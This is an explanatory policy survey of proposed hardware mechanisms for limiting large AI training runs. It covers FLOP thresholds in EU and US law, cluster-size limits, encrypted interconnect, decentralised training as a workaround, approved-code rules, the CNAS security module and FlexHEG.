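# Using secure hardware to limit who can train very large AI models: the main control methods

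## Why training limits might be built into AI chips

Hardware limits on AI training are proposed functions, built into AI chips or the equipment around them, that would restrict the computation used to produce very large AI models. They are one type of hardware-enabled mechanism, a category that also includes functions that only observe or report what a chip does. Most of the limits exist only as published designs, although several use security features that chip makers already ship. The idea has a practical basis because developers of the strongest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and few organisations can obtain that many.

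### What a training run uses

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the model does well on a body of data, and a training run is the whole of this computation, from start to finish. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. This total is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

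An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU in papers, is a processor built to do vast numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual example is Nvidia's H100. A single chip would take thousands of years to complete one of the largest training runs, so developers join many of them into a cluster, a group linked closely enough to train one model together. The fast links between the chips, called the interconnect, matter almost as much as the chips, because each chip does only part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others.

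More computation has so far produced more capable models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to scaling laws, under which performance improves as a power of the computation, data and model size used in training. According to the paper, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about a million times as much computation as the first GPT of 2018, and leading developers typically use more than 100,000 H100 chips. The largest clusters have probably grown since the paper was published.

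A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, if each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed at 16-bit precision, a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster, since chips lose time waiting for data. At that speed, the run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of one chip's work, which is about 2.9 million chip-days, or nearly 8,000 years for one chip. Faster chips would reduce the number needed in proportion.

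### Where the law draws its lines

The 10^26 figure comes from legislation. Lawmakers have used FLOP counts for several years to identify models that deserve extra attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms.

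In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners also had to report large clusters, meaning machines in a single data centre with links faster than 100 Gbit per second and a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. Measured at 16-bit precision, the 29,000 H100s in the example have a top speed of about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so they could have produced a reportable model without being a reportable cluster.

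President Trump revoked that order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Under his own order of June 2026, officials are instead to use a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", and developers take part voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government finished the framework in August but had not published it by September. In October, Conner was still asking which models it covers in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). It is therefore unknown whether the framework uses a FLOP figure at all.

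The American threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model as well as the original run. A chip that counted only the original run would therefore miss some of the operations covered by the law.

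The EU has kept its threshold of 10^25 FLOP and can now enforce it. The European Commission can change the threshold on its own authority, and France and Germany have pressed it to raise the figure, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. At the rate used in the earlier example, 100,000 chips perform 10^25 FLOP in three days, which supports the complaint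 that the threshold is out of date.

These laws impose duties on large training runs but don't forbid them. Hard limits appear only in proposals. The clearest is in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human in which Anthony Aguirre argues against building AI that matches people in every area. He would start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output. The table converts each figure into a number of chips, at the rate used above.

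| FLOP | Origin of the figure | Chip-days | Chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | US order of 2023, for biological sequence data (revoked) | 2,900 | 29 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | US order of 2023 (revoked); California's SB 53 | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | Cap proposed in Keep the Future Human | 29 million | 290,000 |

### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

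All the existing rules rely on companies' own reports. Ansari points out that neither the EU, the US nor the UK has set up an independent technical way to check reported figures or detect unreported training runs. Much of the interest in hardware comes from this lack of verification.

A training run needs data, algorithms and chips, and a government could try to control any of the three. Data and algorithms are very hard to control because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing and send it abroad in minutes. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied this way, so sellers can refuse to supply them and inspectors can count them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time available gives an upper bound on the size of the run their owner could have carried out. Large runs are also hard to hide because they use a lot of power.

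Few firms make high-end AI chips. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that the most advanced factories need. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them could therefore leave almost all other computing unaffected. It would also need the cooperation of only a handful of companies and their governments, which would be much easier to secure than the agreement of every country that has programmers.

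Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to manage because manufacturers can build security features into them.

The argument has weaknesses, several of which its supporters concede. A FLOP limit uses computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for danger, so it measures danger only indirectly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a cap would have to fall over time or become pointless. As chips get faster, a fixed cap would also apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and Keep the Future Human acknowledges that it might eventually apply to individual chips. Chip manufacturing could also become less concentrated, in which case controls would need the cooperation of more firms. These objections seem to count more against a permanent number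 than against controlling chips at all, but they mean that a limit built into hardware would need a safe way to be changed later.

### How a chip can check what it runs

Every proposed control depends on a small set of security techniques, none of them peculiar to AI.

The most basic tool is the digital signature. Its user has two matched keys, which are very long numbers, and keeps one secret while publishing the other. The user can compute a signature for a particular file with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from the matching secret key and that nobody has altered the file since, but they cannot use the public key to sign anything new.

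Chip makers sign each version of a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. At start-up, the chip checks the signature and loads only firmware that passes. An attacker who could replace the key or the code used for this check could defeat it, so designers put both in a protected part of the chip called the root of trust, on which the rest of the chip's security relies. Ansari reports that Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture, and that the chip's start-up process verifies signed firmware before anything else runs.

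Signed firmware protects the chip, but outsiders need attestation to verify which software it has loaded. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of that software, signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and sends out the result. A regulator who trusts the manufacturer's keys can then check what was loaded without visiting the data centre. A trusted execution environment adds a protected area of the processor whose code and data even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A company could use one to run an agreed calculation, such as adding up the FLOP in a training run, and share a signed answer without revealing its model or data.

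People use hardware security features every day, mostly without noticing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives several examples. Features in the iPhone's chips prevent the installation of unauthorised apps. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games use a security component in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

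The iPhone is the closest parallel to a training limit, because its manufacturer restricts what the phone's own owner can do. In most commercial uses, security features protect the owner from a thief or a hacker. A training limit would have to withstand the chip's owner, who may have a laboratory and plenty of money and time. Aguirre says the features in phones and laptops have generally proved quite secure. CNAS agrees that much of the needed functionality already exists, but warns that manufacturers do not usually design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. For training limits, this warning matters more than the good security record, because nearly all of that record comes from easier conditions.

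### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts proposals for governing AI chips by function. Monitoring detects what someone is using the chips for. Verification gives a regulator or a treaty partner grounds to believe a claim about that use. Enforcement constrains or penalises behaviour that breaks the rule.

If a company says it has kept a training run below 10^26 FLOP, monitoring would give a rough idea of whether the claim is plausible, for example from a cloud provider's billing records or the data centre's electricity meter. Verification would use a signed record of the operations performed, which the regulator can check without seeing the model. Enforcement would use a chip that stops at the limit whatever the company says. Even good monitoring may not give anyone the power to intervene, and a chip can in principle enforce a limit without reporting anything to anyone. Enforcement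 without reporting interests people who worry about surveillance, and CNAS insists that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor "back doors".

The three functions are at different stages of development. Ansari rates several measures as deployable now, including billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls and suspending a customer's cloud account. These all work with existing chips. He says on-chip FLOP counting and hardware off-switches need research and development, and he classes chip-level networking restrictions as speculative.

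Four hardware controls recur in the literature, and all four are meant for enforcement, even where they also produce evidence.

- A limit on cluster size would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a restricted set of other chips, so that nobody could join enough of them for a very large run.
- An approved-code rule would make the chip run only software that an authority has signed or that carries some other proof of compliance.
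- A limit on computation or data would count what goes into a training run and halt the run at a set total.
- An expiring permission would require the chip to receive a fresh operating licence at intervals, failing which it would slow down or stop.

### How the idea developed

Several of these controls had been proposed by 2023. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed chips that would run only programs carrying a mathematical proof that they met a safety specification. Their suggested applications included programs with a built-in expiry date and chips that needed a steady "crypto drip" of digital tokens to keep working, so that whoever issued the tokens could shut systems down by withholding them. They credit the token idea to a June 2022 post by Aguirre. They wanted to keep control of AI far more capable than people, and acknowledged that some parts of the scheme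 did not yet exist. Yonadav Shavit published a more modest design the same year. In Ansari's summary, firmware would save snapshots of a model during training so that inspectors could later check how a company had used its chips.

The motive for such limits later shifted toward enforcing export controls. In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce asked for public comment on technical measures of this kind. In January 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware or operating licence was out of date. CNAS considered export enforcement the most promising early use and left international agreements on large training runs for later.

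More detailed designs followed in 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a fixed set of chips allowed to communicate at full speed, and a scheme of "offline" licences. James Petrie and colleagues proposed FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), in which a second, programmable processor checks what the AI chip does. That August, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at the workshop behind the report by O'Gara and colleagues, which is largely a list of open problems. By April 2026 Ansari had collected twenty mechanisms from the literature. He complained that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists had written nearly all of the governance literature without asking whether anyone could build the mechanisms. That criticism seems a little harsh on the RAND and FlexHEG work, but it is fair to much of the rest.

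### Who may train, how much, and what

"Limiting training" can mean at least three things, and a control that achieves one may do nothing for another.

The aim may be to limit who can train large models. Export rules work this way, as would any system in which a chip functions only for a recognised holder. These controls don't stop a recognised holder from training a very large model. That requires a separate limit on the size of a training run, which would apply to a respected company as much as to a criminal. Such a limit relies on the link between computation and capability, so it shares that link's weaknesses.

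The remaining aim is to control what goes into a run, or what sort of model comes out. The 2023 US order did this to a small extent by setting a lower threshold for biological data. By the arithmetic above, 29 chips could reach that threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. Many university departments could manage this, so a limit on size alone would also cover a great deal of harmless work. Singling out the biological runs would require a way to establish what data was used. CNAS suggested that reporting rules of this kind might one day require formal proof of which dataset a developer had used.

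### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases make it easier to compare the controls. All of them use the chip from the worked example.

In one scenario, someone steals a batch of 30,000 working AI chips and installs them in a data centre that inspectors can't reach. The new owner has no permission to train anything, files no reports and has time to take the chips apart. If nothing stopped it, the batch would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days, and would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under ten. The problem is controlling who may train when an opponent has physical possession of the chips and little to lose.

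In the second case, a company has legally bought 100,000 chips and has a permit for one training run of up to 10^26 FLOP. It reaches that limit on the 29th day but keeps training, and by the 100th day it has used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The user's identity is known, and checks on location or ownership would find no violation. But inspectors can visit the company, and it has contracts and a reputation to protect, so the risk of leaving visible traces of tampering might deter it, though it would not deter a thief.

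The third case has thirty sites with 1,000 chips each, under different owners or at least different names. Each site alone would look harmless because it would need nearly eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. By pooling their work over ordinary network connections, the sites could in theory match the stolen batch and finish in about 97 days, though slow links would delay them by an amount that depends on the training method. The cluster rule in the 2023 US order would have missed them because it covered only machines in a single data centre. The reporting duty for models would still have applied to the finished model, but it relied on the developers to come forward.

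## Limits on how many chips can work together

The thirty scattered sites would lose time to slow connections. A limit on cluster size would deliberately impose the same kind of delay within and between data centres, without slowing the individual chips.

### Why large runs need fast links

In data parallelism, the most common way to train large models, many copies of the model work on different portions of the data at once. In each training step, every copy computes a gradient, a list of adjustments to the model based on its portion of the data. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same adjustments, so they stay identical. A gradient has an entry for every number in the model, so it is about as large as the model. The largest models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them across several chips, which must pass intermediate results to each other many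 times within a step.

The gradient for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighbouring chips, carries 900 GB per second, according to the survey *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), so it would move that gradient in about a sixth of a second. At 1 GB per second, the transfer would take about 140 seconds. A large run typically takes a step every few seconds, so chips on the slower link would be idle nearly all the time. Even NVLink causes some delay, since by the survey's calculation, raising its speed to 2,000 GB per second would cut theoretical training time by 37 per cent.

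Running a finished model, called inference, needs far less outside communication than training, because users send and receive only text. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is only a few bytes. A 1 GB/s connection could carry hundreds of millions of tokens per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes making the connections between groups of chips fast enough for tokens but too slow for gradients. A large training run might then take 100 times as long as on the same chips with fast links. Even inference on a large model needs several closely linked chips, so very small groups would prevent large-model inference as well, which some governments might want.

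Limiting how many chips can work together is appealing largely because buyers could still run models and train small ones. They would lose only the ability to assemble a large cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the limit as a more targeted alternative to refusing to sell chips at all.

### The 2023 request for comment

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, brought the idea into export policy with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The document tightened the rules on selling advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. It also asked the public for technical ways to stop such chips from working together in numbers large enough to train "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". The bureau suggested that it could exempt products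 with a suitable limit from the controls.

Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips, along with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips would communicate with each other at high speed, but the product would exchange no more than 1 GB per second with anything outside it. The limit needed to cover only incoming or outgoing data, presumably because chips must both send and receive quickly to exchange gradients efficiently.

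The bureau asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked about their cost, time to market and likely demand. In December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the comment deadline to 17 January 2024. The figures of 256 chips and 1 GB per second were illustrations in this consultation and never had the force of a rule.

They are still useful for working out what such a limit would do. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a group of 256 chips would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. This calculation uses the bureau's example, which is not a proposed setting. The group would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three years. It would pass 10^23 FLOP, the revoked US order's threshold for biological data, in 11 days, so the limit would do little about dangerous models that need only a small training run. The limit would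 also weaken as chips improved. Chips ten times as fast would cut the 31 years to three, so whoever set the limit would have to keep lowering the permitted number of chips.

### Three ways to define the group

The published designs differ mainly in who decides which chips belong together, and whether anyone can change the decision later.

In RAND's fixed set, the choice of which chips belong is final. O'Gara and colleagues, including Gabriel Kulp, lead author of the RAND design, describe a pod of AI chips in which each chip is authorised to connect at high speed only with others in the pod and can communicate only very slowly with anything outside it. Each chip's root of trust protects this arrangement. In the Commerce Department's version, the root of trust holds the signing key that each device uses to prove to the others that it belongs to the pod. The chips would also test themselves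 for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found any.

An adjustable cap limits how many chips can connect without fixing which ones. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It connects to only a set number of other chips, and only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change that number. It periodically checks the cap and restricts or cuts its connections if the authority has lowered it. The cap could also limit the total speed of these connections. A regulator could use the same hardware to allow an established developer a large cluster and an unknown customer a small one.

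In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes giving each chip an allow-list of the particular chips it can connect to, with the hardware blocking all other connections. In a stricter variant, each pair of chips would need explicit permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold them. Aguirre suggests that short allow-lists could also limit how fast a model runs, because fewer chips could work on its answers.

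The fixed set needs the least administration because nobody has to run a service that issues permissions. If the chips accept no instructions to enlarge the group, an attacker can't forge one. But the fixed set treats every owner alike for the life of the hardware. A cap or list that an authority can change remotely is much more useful, though attackers can target the mechanism for changing it. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can build such a system that a moderately resourced opponent couldn't easily bypass.

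### Enforcing the limit with encryption

Some component has to enforce the limit, and O'Gara and colleagues find problems with each candidate. Data centres already use management software that shows how a cluster is configured. This software would be the easiest place to start if the owner cooperated, but it is unclear whether it could prevent an uncooperative owner from bypassing it. Data centres combine equipment from different suppliers in different layouts, so one program might not work for all of them.

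Enforcing the limit in the chips or network switches avoids relying on that software, but each component has information only about its immediate surroundings. For example, a switch can detect the devices plugged into it but cannot directly measure the whole cluster.

With encrypted interconnect, whoever issued the keys could limit the number of chips working together without mapping every cable. Each high-performance chip would encrypt everything it sent to other chips, and a chip without the right key could not decrypt what it received. O'Gara and colleagues note that James Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, have also discussed this use of encryption.

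Chip owners have their own reasons to want the connections between chips encrypted. Encryption would stop a thief who tapped the connections from copying a valuable model or its training data. Confidential computing, which hides a customer's work even from the machine's owner, would probably require encrypted links for jobs that use several chips. Nvidia's H100 already has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic between a single chip and its host computer, but the NVLink connections between chips would probably need similar circuits. If manufacturers don't add them, chips could challenge one another at random moments to prove their identities, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that to be less secure.

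This commercial demand makes encrypted interconnect more likely to reach the market than a part designed only to restrict the buyer. Encrypted interconnect would not determine how much data a permitted group of chips may send outside the group, and the most serious objection to cluster limits concerns that question.

### Training over slow connections

Cluster limits rely on training needing constant, heavy communication between chips, and researchers have spent years trying to reduce that need. In DiLoCo, a family of methods developed largely at Google, each copy of the model trains on its own for many steps before the copies combine their results. Compression then reduces the amount of data in each exchange. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that such methods could in theory support large training runs over connections slower than 100 Mbit per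 second. The Commerce Department's example uses 1 GB per second, which is 80 times as fast, so a limit at that level would hardly affect these runs.

The best evidence that this works in practice is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using groups of chips that volunteers connected over the ordinary internet. Anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave during training. Each participant trained for 30 steps, then sent a summary of the changes, compressed more than 146-fold. Multiplying the two figures gives a more than 4,000-fold reduction in the data sent, compared with sending a full gradient at every step. Rahman reports that the participants' chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

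The resulting model was respectable but not close to the best. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, while LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 per cent and Meta's model 84.3 per cent. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data with different recipes. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 is evidence about the method but provides little evidence about whether it can produce models that compete with current ones.

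Earlier training runs over the internet did worse. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 112 H100s, scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2 per cent at the stage of training that Lidin and colleagues tested, which is about the same as random guessing.

Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are newer and more powerful than the H100. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a training run that relaxed this requirement by splitting the model among participants. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Relative to its pooled computing power, the run processed data 63 per cent as efficiently as H100s in a data centre, and the finished model nearly matched one trained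 centrally.

As of July 2026, Covenant-72B appears to have been the largest run of this kind on public record. The table compares these runs with two of OpenAI's models. The figure for Covenant-72B is Rahman's, and those for the OpenAI models are estimates he quotes from the research group Epoch AI. The other figures follow from the standard rule of six FLOP per model parameter per training token. The last column applies the earlier arithmetic to one group of 256 chips.

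| Training run | Connections | FLOP | Time for one group of 256 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3 days |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 7 days |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 33 days |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 54 days |
| GPT-4 | Data centre | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6.5 years |
| GPT-5 | Data centre | 6.6 × 10^25 | 20 years |

GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and developers have released stronger models since. A single group of 256 chips, which the Commerce Department's example would have allowed, could have completed the Covenant-72B run in under two months. So no public training run over the internet has yet produced a model that such a limit would have prevented.

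### How far the objection goes

The main dispute is whether this will remain true. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated much larger runs and concluded that a determined, well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed legal threshold with hardware dispersed in small groups. He assumed smaller groups and slower connections than the Commerce Department's 256-chip limit would allow, so his conclusion should apply at least as strongly to a limit like that one.

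The simulation's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies training at once. Rahman has to extrapolate from these to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust, but says the exact values become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data, which at that scale would mean tens of trillions of different tokens.

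Even on these assumptions, dispersed training is inefficient. When many copies train separately, they learn different things, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Small sites also have too little memory for the largest models, so the developer trains a smaller model for longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only about as good as a well-planned central run could with a fifth of the computation. Under a legal threshold, the dispersed run would count as the full 10^26 FLOP, although its danger would presumably be closer to that of the smaller run.

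A stricter limit might restore some of the control's effect. Rahman dismisses caps on internet speed because fast broadband is cheap and there are too many customers to check. Those objections don't apply to a limit built into the chip, which users couldn't remove by buying faster broadband. In his simulation, reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 Mbit per second raised the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run about ninetyfold. But at 10 Mbit per second, loading the 140 GB model from the earlier example would take 31 hours, so the limit would also burden legitimate users. Better compression could also make the limit less effective.

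A limit on links is also aimed only at pretraining, the first and longest phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Rahman, developers can spread the later phases across separate sites more easily. These phases include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks.

The most convincing reply is that governments need not rely only on limiting the links between chips. Dispersed training is inefficient, so it takes more chips in total, and a register of chip owners would make it harder to assemble a large hidden stock. Rahman recommends combining chip tracking with inspections, ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even those with modest computing speed.

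According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), policy writers often confuse the two methods in its title. In distributed training, a developer spreads a run over several clusters. In decentralised training, a community pools its contributions, as in the training of Covenant-72B. Both methods make large runs harder to detect and shut down. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain relevant because both methods still need chips, and because a company using several of its own data centres is much easier to find and hold responsible than hundreds of volunteers.

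Supporters of hardware controls have become cautious about limits on cluster size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development worldwide, expects fixed sets of chips to bring modest benefits in the near term and calls their long-term value increasingly questionable. O'Gara and colleagues think that better decentralised training would weaken cluster limits more than it would weaken licensing or location checks. On present evidence, a cluster limit would make very large runs slower and more expensive for anyone trying to evade it, but nobody can estimate well how long that effect would last.

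### Broken chips and other users

A more practical problem is that chips fail. Rahman notes that Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a group of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days. Many failures need only a repair or a restart, but some chips will need replacing. A fixed set that could not accept replacements would shrink with each chip it lost.

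O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is a secure way to update a pod's membership so that the owner can replace broken hardware. A procedure for admitting a genuine replacement might also admit an unauthorised chip. An adjustable cap would make repairs easier because it restricts only the number of partner chips, not their identities. With an allow-list, someone would have to approve every replacement, and a large data centre could need approvals constantly.

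Scientific computing is harder to accommodate. Climate models and molecular simulations can also use thousands of processors that exchange results continually, sometimes the same chips that developers use for AI. A limit on connections restricts these calculations just as it restricts AI training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns of unintended harm to other work and recommends designs that leave consumer uses unaffected. Enforcing the limit through network switches would make such harm more likely, because switches carry traffic for many purposes.

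A regulator with an adjustable cap could allow a weather service to use a larger cluster. But the same cluster could then be used to train a large AI model, and the regulator couldn't tell the two uses apart from the cap alone. The regulator would have to trust the weather service or add a check on the software it ran. With a fixed set, the regulator couldn't grant an exemption, and the service would have to buy unrestricted chips under some other arrangement.

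### The three test cases

If the stolen batch of 30,000 chips consisted of fixed sets of 256, the thief would have about 117 separate groups, each needing 31 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The thief could still run existing models and train small ones straight away. To do a larger run, the thief would have to either break the hardware protections, which they would have plenty of time to do, or train over slow links, a method covered by a growing research literature. The other two designs might offer less protection, because chips stolen from a large authorised cluster could keep their permission to work together, and the authority might have no way to reach them to withdraw it.

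The company with 100,000 chips and a permit for 10^26 FLOP poses a different problem, because it needs a large cluster for the run that its permit allows. Limiting the size of the cluster would slow the run without capping its total computation. If the regulator lets the company connect all its chips, the run will reach the permitted total on the 29th day, and the connections will not prevent it from continuing. With a cap of 29,000 chips, the run would reach that total at about the 100th day and could still continue. Meanwhile, the company could use its remaining chips to train two more models of the same size.

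The limit's effect on the thirty sites with 1,000 chips each depends on the size of the permitted group. A limit of 1,000 chips or more would have no effect within each site. With a limit of 256, each site would have to split its chips into four groups, but an allowance of 1 GB per second would still be more than enough for methods like the one behind Covenant-72B. The sites might still take far longer than the theoretical 97 days, because their target of 10^26 FLOP is more than 200 times what Covenant-72B used. A register showing that the same people controlled all 30,000 chips would probably hinder them more than the limit on connections.

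## Chips that run only approved code

Under a rule about code, chips could join clusters of any size, but they would run only programs that an authority had approved. A limit on connections, by contrast, restricts a weather service as much as an AI company, because it applies whatever the chips are computing.

### Three controls that sound alike

"Approved code" can mean signed firmware, attestation, or approval of the training program itself. Only the last would limit training directly, and nobody appears to sell it.

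Signed firmware is standard. In Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, the hardware also prevents changes to the firmware between restarts (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Some devices also have rollback protection, which blocks old firmware versions so that an owner can't reinstall one with a known flaw. But a training program is ordinary software that runs on top of the firmware, and the owner can write or replace it, so an H100 can train any model its owner likes even though it accepts only approved firmware.

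Attestation is also sold commercially, as part of confidential computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using it to document training. In EQTY Lab's method, keys inside the processors sign a record of the software that loads first, and another key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The signatures make a false record hard to produce, but as Petrie and Aarne point out, the developer can still run different software and produce no record. Attestation therefore supports verification but can't enforce rules by itself. A regulator could make it compulsory by renewing a chip's operating licence only after auditors had received acceptable records.

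Outsiders also have to trust parts of the system that they cannot check. The security firm CENSUS tested attestation on Google cloud machines with H100s and found that the main steps worked, but that outsiders could not independently verify the firmware those steps relied on. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that customers can use the feature without changing their applications, but researchers who want to examine it have few detailed specifications to work from. This may not bother a bank that already trusts Nvidia, but it would probably bother a government that suspects the company of cooperating with Washington.

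With workload approval, the chip would check the program itself and block anything unapproved, much as an iPhone blocks unauthorised apps. The nearest public demonstration involved running a finished model. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a project with Mithril Security in which one party leased a model to another, who ran it on their own machines. Security features in the Intel processors kept the model secret, reported how much the borrower used it and let the lender switch it off. The partners said that slow performance and certain hardware attacks were still obstacles to real use.

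### The CNAS security module

CNAS proposes building on signed firmware with a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware, its software and any operating licence it needed were valid and up to date. Today's start-up check confirms that firmware is genuine. Because the module would also check that it was recent, the manufacturer could force every owner to install a security fix. The manufacturer could use the same mechanism to impose new restrictions on chips sold years earlier.

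The module's rules would be written later. CNAS says that governments need not use the features as soon as they are on the chips. That makes the proposal easier to adopt, since nobody has to settle the rules first. The module can ensure that a chip has the current rule installed, but someone still has to write a rule that separates permitted training from forbidden training, which is the hardest part.

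CNAS thinks manufacturers could probably add the missing parts with moderate effort, and that physical security would be the main difficulty. It suggests starting with firmware updates for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Any such scheme would need the manufacturer's help, because the chips accept only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

### FlexHEG's second processor

FlexHEG moves the checking from the AI chip to a second processor, called the guarantee processor in later versions of the design. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), this processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and its memory, and sits between the chip and everything outside the enclosure.

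Instructions and data from the developer's computers first reach the guarantee processor, which checks them against its rules and passes them on or blocks them. An "interlock" prevents the AI chip from executing any instruction that the guarantee processor has not marked as permitted. Results leave in encrypted form, along with a signed record of how the chip produced them, and only approved recipients can decrypt them. If a recipient is another FlexHEG chip, its guarantee processor can take the record into account. The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and several authorised parties would have to sign any change to them. The chip can enforce the rules without sending anything to a regulator.

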